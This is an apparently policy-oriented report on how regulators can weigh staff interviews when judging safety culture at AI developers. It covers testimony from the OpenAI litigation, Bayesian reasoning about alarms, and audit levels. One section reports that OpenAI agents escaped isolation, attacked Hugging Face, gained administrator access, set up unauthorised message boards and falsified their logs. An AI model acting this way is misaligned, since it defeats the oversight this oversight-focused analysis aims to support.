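The interviews produced one forecast for a specific year. CNN reported in March 2024 that people at AI companies had privately given Gladstone estimates of between 4 and 20 per cent for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" that year. Gladstone cautioned that the estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened in 2024. This doesn't prove the forecasters wrong, since events with a 4 per cent chance usually don't happen, but 20 per cent now looks very high. Staff at a frontier developer know what its security is like, but they may not be good at predicting catastrophes.

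### Did OpenAI's models skip safety reviews?

OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review important new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that its Bing search engine had used an early version of the model in a small test that the board had not reviewed beforehand.

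Kokotajlo's account is probably the best example so far of a former AI company employee being right about a safety procedure. He described a specific event that someone at Microsoft could look up. A published account of how OpenAI prepared GPT-4 probably would not have revealed it. OpenAI has said it spent six months on safety work before releasing the model, which can be true even though a partner was already testing an early version on customers.

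Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another incident under oath in 2026. She was testifying in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Sam Altman, the head of the company, once told her incorrectly that its lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. If she remembers correctly, Altman misinformed a senior colleague about whether a safety check applied, which is very relevant to safety culture. The lawyers' messages from the time could show whether this happened.

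Murati's other testimony was less one-sided than some headlines about it. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she accused Altman of telling people contradictory things and undermining her. She also said that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive when the board removed him in November 2023, and had pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully. She now runs a competing company, which gives her a possible motive for criticising Altman but doesn't explain why she also testified in his favour.

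An earlier inquiry examined the board's reasons for removing Altman. A committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives and others, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and that the directors had not removed him out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require them to remove him.

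OpenAI can fairly claim that the lawyers' findings answer people who think the directors were trying to stop a dangerous model. The lawyers could question both sides and check their accounts against documents from the time, which Gladstone couldn't do. But they were investigating why the directors acted, not whether engineers could delay a launch. OpenAI was also their client, and outsiders can't examine the evidence behind the summary.

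Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who had become the board's chair, responded by citing WilmerHale's conclusion. Both accounts could be true. If Altman misled the directors about safety procedures, they could have lost trust in him without believing that any particular product was dangerous. Murati may have been describing one of the occasions Toner had in mind, so their statements can't be assumed to describe two separate incidents.

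Toner also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing it without telling them. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly neutral, but Toner, who has no such connection to him, agrees with her on this point.

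### How much is sworn testimony worth?

Lawyers in the Musk case could challenge each witness, which nobody could do to Gladstone's sources. The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers got Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, to acknowledge that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million. An official holding confidential interviews might not think to ask about an employee's financial stake.

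Both sides also used the same witnesses for different purposes. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Toner and the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever when they attacked Altman's credibility. OpenAI played recorded testimony from Murati and another former director, Tasha McCauley, to show that the company's leaders had believed they needed enormous outside investment. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI himself.

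The trial didn't settle who was telling the truth. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had sued too late. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and it had no reason to rule on whether a model had skipped a safety review. The lawyers were arguing about a nonprofit and its money, so they asked about safety only where it helped their side.

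Press reports of testimony can be wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati accused Musk of "creating chaos" among top executives, whereas Khaleej Times reports that she accused Altman. The second version is much more plausible, since Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018, the year Murati joined the company. An agency using her evidence should read the transcript.

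### What OpenAI's researchers told METR

METR's investigators interviewed OpenAI staff about the Hugging Face attack, but not about safety culture. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, asking what the agents had done and how OpenAI had put together the data it was sharing.

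Under their agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues investigated seven questions, nearly all about the agents. They did not examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how it had conducted its own inquiry, or what it planned to change.

Even so, several of the researchers said something a safety culture interviewer would want to pursue: the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. OpenAI had disclosed much the same in a conference talk. It also told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June, eleven days before the exercises began.

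The implications for safety culture depend heavily on when people at OpenAI noticed these things. If engineers knew in June that a model had taken control of the store and the company went ahead in July without fixing the problem, that would be strong evidence of a weak safety culture. If they discovered it only while investigating the attack, the weakness was in their monitoring. The investigators' agreement didn't cover this, but a government interviewer could settle it by asking each of the nine researchers when they first heard about the message boards, and from whom.

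The investigation also shows the advantage of returning with more questions. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied a limited selection of transcripts (records of the agents' actions and reasoning). After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300. To check how complete these were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that sent it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. They also praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and cited time with them as one reason for bringing in outsiders early.

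OpenAI kept considerable control over what the public learned, because it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

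A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself has called for much broader inquiries, covering safeguards and root causes, which it thinks could take weeks or months.

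The attack also makes it harder to check interviews against records. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified actions, so the log showed one command when the agent had run another. The falsifications that investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. Nuclear inspectors can generally assume that a plant's equipment isn't trying to mislead them, but at an AI developer, an engineer's memory may occasionally be more reliable than the log.

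### Do staff feel able to discuss risks?

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI systems potentially taking over AI research. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier developers and four were former employees of such companies. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

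All the participants from frontier developers said their colleagues regularly discussed AI systems that improve themselves, and that their companies encouraged this. One was impressed that leaders were "aware of these worries and talk openly about them". Another contrasted this with universities, where people feared losing funding if they raised the subject. These researchers evidently didn't consider the topic taboo, which is a good sign by Schein's standard.

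The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom only 25 agreed to take part, and found ten of those 25 through recommendations and professional contacts. Employees who feel free to discuss risks at work are probably more willing to discuss them with an interviewer. Only one person identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody knows whether a second person would have found the same ones. Like Gladstone, Field and colleagues didn't name each participant's company.

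Talking about a risk is also different from giving something up to reduce it. The interviewers asked whether people discussed self-improving AI and whether they were worried or excited, but not whether such a discussion had ever delayed a project. Gladstone's sources and these researchers could therefore all be right, even about the same company, because its leaders might welcome alarming conversations without postponing a launch.

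Jan Leike led a team at OpenAI working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. Leike then joined Anthropic, a competitor.

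Leike's remark about safety culture is a general judgement that few outsiders could check. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, which is much easier to verify. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem his team worked on. *Fortune* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that. OpenAI's allocation records would show whether these claims are accurate.

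Current employees have been much less willing than former ones to criticise their companies under their own names. Four signatories of the *Right to Warn* letter worked at OpenAI at the time, and all four signed anonymously. The OpenAI signatories who gave their names had already left the company.

Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026 and called for a pause to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. The Associated Press reported that Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over similar concerns, said he had advised Coxon before the resignation. The two resignations therefore aren't fully independent pieces of evidence, though that doesn't make Coxon insincere. Both men were mainly worried about where the technology is heading, and a person can believe that the whole industry should stop while still thinking that their own employer runs its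 safety tests well.

Former staff don't all agree about which risks the companies neglect. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction was distracting people from present dangers such as the military use of AI. If an interviewer asked her and Coxon whether their companies took safety seriously, they might give the same answer for almost opposite reasons.

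Anthropic responded that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. A pause delays a company's work and costs it money, so it is better evidence of the company's priorities than a statement of values. Some analysts suspect that the companies' warnings are also meant to please investors and shape future regulation. If so, an alarming statement from a company isn't necessarily an admission against its interests.

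### Which claims stand up?

| Claim | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 without the safety board's review | Confirmed | Microsoft first denied it, then admitted it |
| OpenAI's agents evaded isolation and attacked Hugging Face | Confirmed | Outside investigators examined the transcripts and messages |
| Altman wrongly told Murati that a model could skip the safety board | Disputed | Both sides fought over his credibility, and the jury made no finding |
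| The board's removal of Altman had nothing to do with safety | Disputed | WilmerHale and Toner give different accounts, and the full report is not public |
| OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Disputed | Leike and OpenAI disagree, and the company has not published how it allocated computing power |
| An unnamed company was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down | Unverifiable | Nobody outside Gladstone knows which company, or what the employee saw |
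| An unnamed company gamed its safety tests | Unverifiable | The same problem, although the source had "direct knowledge" |
| Leaders at frontier developers encourage staff to discuss risks | Unverifiable | The speakers are anonymous, and few of those invited agreed to take part |

The last row contains the most reassuring claim in the table, but outsiders can't check it or the accusations Gladstone relayed. An agency that heard either kind of claim would at least know which company the employee worked for.

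The two confirmed claims concern particular events that left records. The disputed claims are harder to classify, because documents that OpenAI or its lawyers presumably still have could settle several of them. Murati's account depends on what the legal team told Altman about one model, and Leike's depends on how many machines his team asked for and received.

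## How should a regulator check and weigh what staff say?

After interviewing staff at an AI developer, officials have to decide how far to change their opinion of the company. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, if they can estimate three numbers: the probability, before any interviews, that the company's safety culture is weak; how often interviews raise concerns at companies with weak cultures; and how often they do so at companies with sound ones. Nobody has measured these numbers for AI developers, so the figures in the example below are invented.

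### What an alarm or a clean result should change

Suppose officials start with a 30 per cent chance that a company's safety culture is weak. Interviews raise an alarm in 60 per cent of weak cultures and 10 per cent of sound ones. Out of 100 such companies, 30 have weak cultures and 70 have sound ones. The interviews raise an alarm at 18 of the 30 and at 7 of the 70, so 18 of the 25 alarms are correct:

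P(weak | alarm) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

The other 75 companies get a clean result, but 12 of them have weak cultures, which is 16 per cent.

Now suppose that coaching by lawyers, or fear of managers, halves the alarm rate in weak cultures to 30 per cent.

| | Chance of a weak culture after an alarm | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff speak fairly freely | 72% | 16% |
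| Coaching or fear halves the alarm rate in weak cultures | 56% | 25% |

A clean result now lowers the estimate only from 30 to 25 per cent, so officials have learned very little from it.

An alarm also counts for less because the example keeps the rate of false alarms at 10 per cent. Coaching might lower that rate too, since a complaint that gets past the lawyers ought to be more credible. If coaching halves the rate, an alarm again raises the chance to 72 per cent, but a clean result still leaves it at 24 per cent. On either assumption, officials shouldn't be reassured when coached staff have no complaints.

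The starting estimate also matters. Officials who began at 10 per cent would reach only 40 per cent after the first kind of alarm, so two people can hear the same interviews and reasonably disagree. It helps if they write down their estimates beforehand.

A second team might then interview different staff and also raise an alarm. If the two results are independent, the chance rises from 72 to 94 per cent. If the second team has only heard the same rumour, the chance should stay at 72 per cent.

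The example treats a whole culture as either weak or sound, which Schein would dispute. Officials can apply the same reasoning to a narrower claim, such as "managers released the model before testing was complete".

### Signs that an account is reliable

Officials can weigh an answer by asking how much more likely staff would be to give it if it were true than if it were false. Staff at almost any company will say "we take safety very seriously", so hearing it should not change officials' view of the company.

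Firsthand detail is more useful, mainly because somebody can check it. ONR tells its inspectors to seek descriptions of specific events and not to take answers at face value. An engineer who was present can usually say who else was there and what happened next, while someone repeating a rumour tends to run out of detail after a question or two. But detail alone doesn't show that an account is accurate, because honest people can misremember details and a coached witness can learn them.

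Two accounts that agree are stronger evidence if neither person got the story from the other, so interviewers should ask each person how they learned what they describe. Independent witnesses normally differ on small points. If five people describe a meeting in the same words, they may have rehearsed, though they may also have attended the same training course.

An answer also deserves extra weight if it could harm the person giving it. A tester has little reason to invent a story in which she skipped a test herself. But interviewers can misjudge the risk to the speaker. An engineer who criticises his own team, for example, may be about to leave it and so have less to lose.

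Agreement between senior and junior staff is valuable mainly when they report a problem. ONR warns that senior interviewees often give political answers and may try to take charge of the interview, so an executive's assurance that all is well adds little. If an executive and a junior tester separately describe the same failure, it probably happened. To help people who don't want to voice criticism themselves, ONR suggests asking what most of the workforce thinks and then "Do you share that view?" Only the second answer gives the employee's own opinion, since the first is hearsay.

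Finally, a regulator should check staff accounts against records. In one of ONR's examples, a worker praises his immediate boss but says that more senior managers care only about the schedule, "especially when there's a milestone payment due". An inspector could compare the dates of those payments with the dates when managers postponed safety work. If there is no pattern, the worker may still be right about the pressure, but the payments are less likely to be the reason for it.

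### Checking accounts against other evidence

An AI developer has several kinds of evidence that officials could compare with what staff tell them.

| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Incident logs | That somebody recorded a failure, and when | How many failures nobody recorded |
| Launch decisions and their timing | Whether managers approved a release before the tests were complete | Whether a worse result would have stopped them |
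| Overridden objections | That somebody objected in writing, and how managers replied | Whether the managers were wrong, or what people said only aloud |
| Anonymous surveys | How many staff share an opinion | Whether the opinion is correct |
| Exit interviews | Whether people who leave give similar reasons | Whether those who stay agree with them |
| Evaluators' observation | How people behave in meetings and during tests | What happened before the evaluators arrived or out of their sight |

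Officials can use interviews and an incident log to check each other. Suppose the log records ten serious failures. Without mentioning the log, officials ask the staff who handled those failures what has gone wrong lately. If the staff bring up eight of the ten, it is fairly reassuring that they mention nothing worse. If they bring up only one, they are holding back or the questions are bad, and interviews that reveal no serious problems at that company should count for little. The share of logged failures that staff mention is a rough estimate of the alarm rate that Bayes' rule requires. The estimate will probably be too high, because people talk more freely about failures the company has already recorded.

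The timing of a launch is easy to misread. A late launch doesn't prove that managers put safety first, since they may have been waiting for computing power or a rival's announcement. But if managers signed the approval two days before a test finished, the test's final result can't have determined their decision.

Objections are most likely to appear in approval emails, decision logs and messages escalating a problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these among the material auditors might examine. An overridden objection isn't necessarily a bad sign, because somebody has to decide. A manager who answered each point with reasons probably took the objection more seriously than one who wrote "noted".

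Brundage and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, and it leaves out anonymous staff surveys and exit interviews. Both would be useful, but officials should find out what questions the company asks in them. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI some credit for risk culture because its framework mentions surveying employees. But the survey it describes covers employees' views on future developments in AI, such as gains in capability, and may not ask about safety concerns. The same framework lets staff report noncompliance anonymously, so an official could ask how many reports the company has received and what it did about them.

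Staff who are leaving have less to fear from their managers, though they may still want a reference or hold shares. The company's personnel department usually conducts exit interviews, so the notes contain only what people were willing to tell the company. An agency might learn more by contacting former staff directly.

A company may also refuse to hand over records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This is reasonable to the extent that companies with something to hide refuse more often than others, but a careful company may also withhold records to protect a trade secret. When financial auditors can't get the evidence they need, they normally qualify their opinion or decline to give one, which is milder than assuming the worst. An agency could similarly publish a finding of "undetermined"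 and list the records the company withheld.

### From conflicting accounts to a finding

Suppose a developer releases a model on a Thursday, and a month later officials interview its staff. A tester tells them that on the Monday before the release she found that the model's hacking ability exceeded the company's limit. She says she asked for a week's delay and "they ignored me". The head of product says he took her warning seriously and had another team repeat the test, which the model passed.

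Two of the tester's colleagues support her. One knows the story only from her, so his account adds nothing. The other attended a meeting on Tuesday and remembers the head of product saying that the date would hold "unless the retest is a disaster".

The officials ask for the records. The tester did send a warning on Monday, and the head of product ordered a repeat test on Tuesday. He approved the release on Wednesday evening, after the second team told him that half the runs were done and looked fine. The team finished the runs on Friday, the day after the release, and the model passed. When the officials show him these dates, he admits that he approved the release early, but says he would have withdrawn the model if the remaining runs had gone badly.

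The officials also look at the company's four previous releases. One was nine days late because of a failed test. No test gave a worrying result before the other three, so they don't show how the company responds to such results.

Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a chance to correct factual errors before auditors reach their conclusions, and recording any objections. The officials do this, and the company points out that its safety framework allows managers to approve a release on partial results. The officials read the framework and find that it allows this only if the safety lead agrees in writing, and nobody can find a written agreement.

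The officials give claims one of four grades. "Established" requires records and at least one firsthand account. "Probable" means the evidence points one way but another explanation is reasonable. "Undetermined" means they can't tell whether the claim is true, and "rejected" means the evidence contradicts it.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Managers ignored the tester's warning | Rejected | They ordered a repeat test the next day |
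| The company released the model before the repeat test was complete | Established | The records show it, and the head of product admits it |
| The company broke its own framework | Probable | The safety lead's written agreement is missing, but it may exist |
| The launch date influenced the approval | Probable | The remark at the meeting and the early approval suggest it, but an earlier launch did slip |
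| Managers would have released the model even if it had failed | Undetermined | It passed, so they never had to decide |

The tester was wrong that managers had ignored her, perhaps because nobody told her about the repeat test. But her complaint led the officials to discover the early approval, which they would probably have missed otherwise. They should now interview the safety lead and check whether other releases also lack written agreements, because one missing document might be a mistake, but five would suggest that nobody takes the requirement seriously.

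### How much confidence an audit can provide

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit of a developer can justify. Auditors interview staff at all four levels, but get more access to the company's systems and records at the higher ones.

| Level | Role of staff interviews | What auditors still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Key staff explain who reports to whom | That most of what the company tells them is true |
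| 2, moderate | Safety, security, policy and engineering staff explain how they make decisions in practice | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| 3, high | Auditors can interview all relevant staff over several years | That their monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Several independent teams can interview staff at short notice | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks or tampered with hardware before it arrived |

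A first-level audit takes a few weeks and can't reveal gaps between a company's documents and what its staff do. The second level takes months and is the lowest at which interviews could reveal much about safety culture, because auditors compare what staff say with the written policy and records of decisions. They could still miss problems in teams they didn't sample, or something the company had concealed for a long time.

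The authors include an assessment of safety culture across the company's departments only at the third level, where auditors would also have continuous access to internal messages about safety. At the fourth level, auditors would assume the company might be trying to deceive them, and would offer rewards to whistleblowers who exposed hidden computing power or theft.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that assessors could already carry out first-level audits. They recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought the third might be possible by early 2027 if investment began soon. They estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A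 government shouldn't assume that a developer's safety culture is sound just because the company has passed an audit, since a first-level audit would hardly have examined it.

The levels are a proposal, and nobody has shown that audits at each one detect what the paper says they can. Many of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models or companies, so they could benefit if governments adopted the levels. The authors do propose ways to check auditors' work, such as measuring how closely different auditors' ratings agree.

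They also suggest assessing safety culture once or twice a year, because it changes slowly, with extra reviews after serious incidents and new releases. That might suit a settled organisation, but an agency could also add a review after a wave of resignations. If half of a developer's testing team resigned in March, the agency shouldn't wait until December to find out why. The authors' idea that findings should state the conditions they depend on would help here too. For example, a favourable finding might apply only while the current safety lead can still veto a release.

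### Should findings lead to penalties?

People disagree about whether regulators should use findings about safety culture only to decide what to inspect next or also to penalise companies. Wasil and colleagues suggested a minimum score, which could mean serious consequences for a developer with a weak culture.

Norway's experience suggests that this would be difficult. Since 2002, its petroleum regulations have required companies to encourage "a sound health, safety and environment culture", but the regulator left each company to decide what that meant. *Regulating the Intangible*, a study of how the regulator and the companies saw the rule, notes that companies can't easily tell whether they comply, and that it is hard to see how anyone could punish a company for having the wrong culture.

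The study concludes that the requirement is unsuited to "command and control" regulation but useful as a statement of policy, because it made both sides better able to discuss the informal side of safety. It bases this conclusion on the views of people involved, so it doesn't show that the rule prevented accidents. Grote and Weichbrodt, whom the study quotes, were more sceptical and advised regulators to "stay away from safety culture and stick to rules instead". The IAEA has taken a middle position, advising regulators to set a general requirement for companies' management systems instead of regulating safety culture as a whole.

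The invented figures also show why an alarm is a poor basis for a fine. If an agency fined all 25 companies where interviews raised an alarm, it would punish seven with sound cultures. Inspecting all 25 more closely would take up some of those seven companies' time but give them a chance to clear themselves.

Penalties also give companies a reason to rehearse their staff's answers. Even a company with nothing to hide would do this, since its lawyers would worry that an engineer might say something careless. As the example showed, officials would then learn very little from a clean result. Regulators can make rehearsal harder by arriving unannounced, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024) recommends to counter "pre-positioning" by companies. Interviewers can also ask an engineer to open the last concern she reported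 and explain what happened to it. This is harder to prepare for than a question about the policy on reporting concerns, which she can easily memorise.

Regulators may also punish the wrong people. Wiig (2024) argues that health regulators often say they want to look at whole systems and then penalise individuals, partly because that is what their powers allow. At an AI developer, the easiest person to blame would be the engineer who admitted skipping a test. If she lost her job because of it, her colleagues would be unlikely to admit anything in the next round of interviews.

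The best argument for penalties is that companies may ignore findings that have no consequences. The warnings at NASA and Texas City, for example, did not prevent the accidents. One interviewee in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's study, who otherwise wanted early advice and informal support, said enforcement "can sometimes be very positive for culture".

After studying a company's culture, ONR can take formal enforcement action or the milder step of increasing its oversight. In one of its examples, ONR put a company under "enhanced attention", partly because of a finding that senior leaders were not committed enough to safety. Inspectors later planned a second assessment to help decide whether the company could return to routine oversight. Extra attention takes up a company's time and money, so it puts some pressure on the company without a court case. It also gives staff a reason to say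 what inspectors want to hear at the second assessment, so inspectors should rely more on records at that stage.

A sensible rule would be to use interviews to decide where to look, and to base penalties on what officials find there. In the invented case, the agency could use the approval, the test report and the missing agreement, rather than the tester's statement, to penalise the company for breaking its framework. It should also be able to penalise companies that coach staff to mislead officials or that punish staff for talking. Some staff would still hold back, because an honest answer could lead inspectors to a damaging document.

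### When assessors become too lenient

A regulator that avoids penalties and talks to the same people every month may become too friendly with them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency used 49 interviews in 13 countries to study the relationship between nuclear regulators and the companies they oversee. It describes a regulator as sometimes a "police officer" and sometimes a "coach". Too much policing can weaken a company's sense that safety is its own responsibility, and too much coaching can undermine the regulator's independence.

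The interviewees generally favoured a cooperative relationship based on trust, though one advised being "friendly but not friends". They all worked for regulators or nuclear companies, or had recently retired from them, so they might be expected to prefer cooperation. The study also cites research on past failures in which regulators were slow to act or, in one case, "simply too trusting". Inspectors need time to get to know a company, but they can lose their objectivity if they stay too long in one role.

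A lenient assessor can do as much damage as a company lawyer who coaches staff. Suppose an official has known an engineer for two years. The engineer mentions that a monitoring system keeps failing and adds, "we're fixing that". The official believes him and leaves the failures out of the report. If such omissions halve the alarm rate in weak cultures, clean results become as uninformative as they are when staff are coached.

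Money can make assessors lenient too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), cited by Brundage and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Leniency would be harder to detect in a report on safety culture, because nobody can recheck its findings with an instrument.

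Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors' independence by never tying their pay to the result and by barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. But they would let recent employees of developers work on narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor, because few people have the necessary expertise. Embedded evaluators would need similar rules and should be replaced regularly.

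An agency can also ask an official who has never visited the company to read the interview notes and grade the claims separately. ONR recommends recording interviews where possible, partly so that other inspectors can look for bias in the analysis. But a nervous engineer is likely to say less when recorded. For sensitive subjects, it may be better to have a second official take full notes and to remove the names before anyone else reads them.
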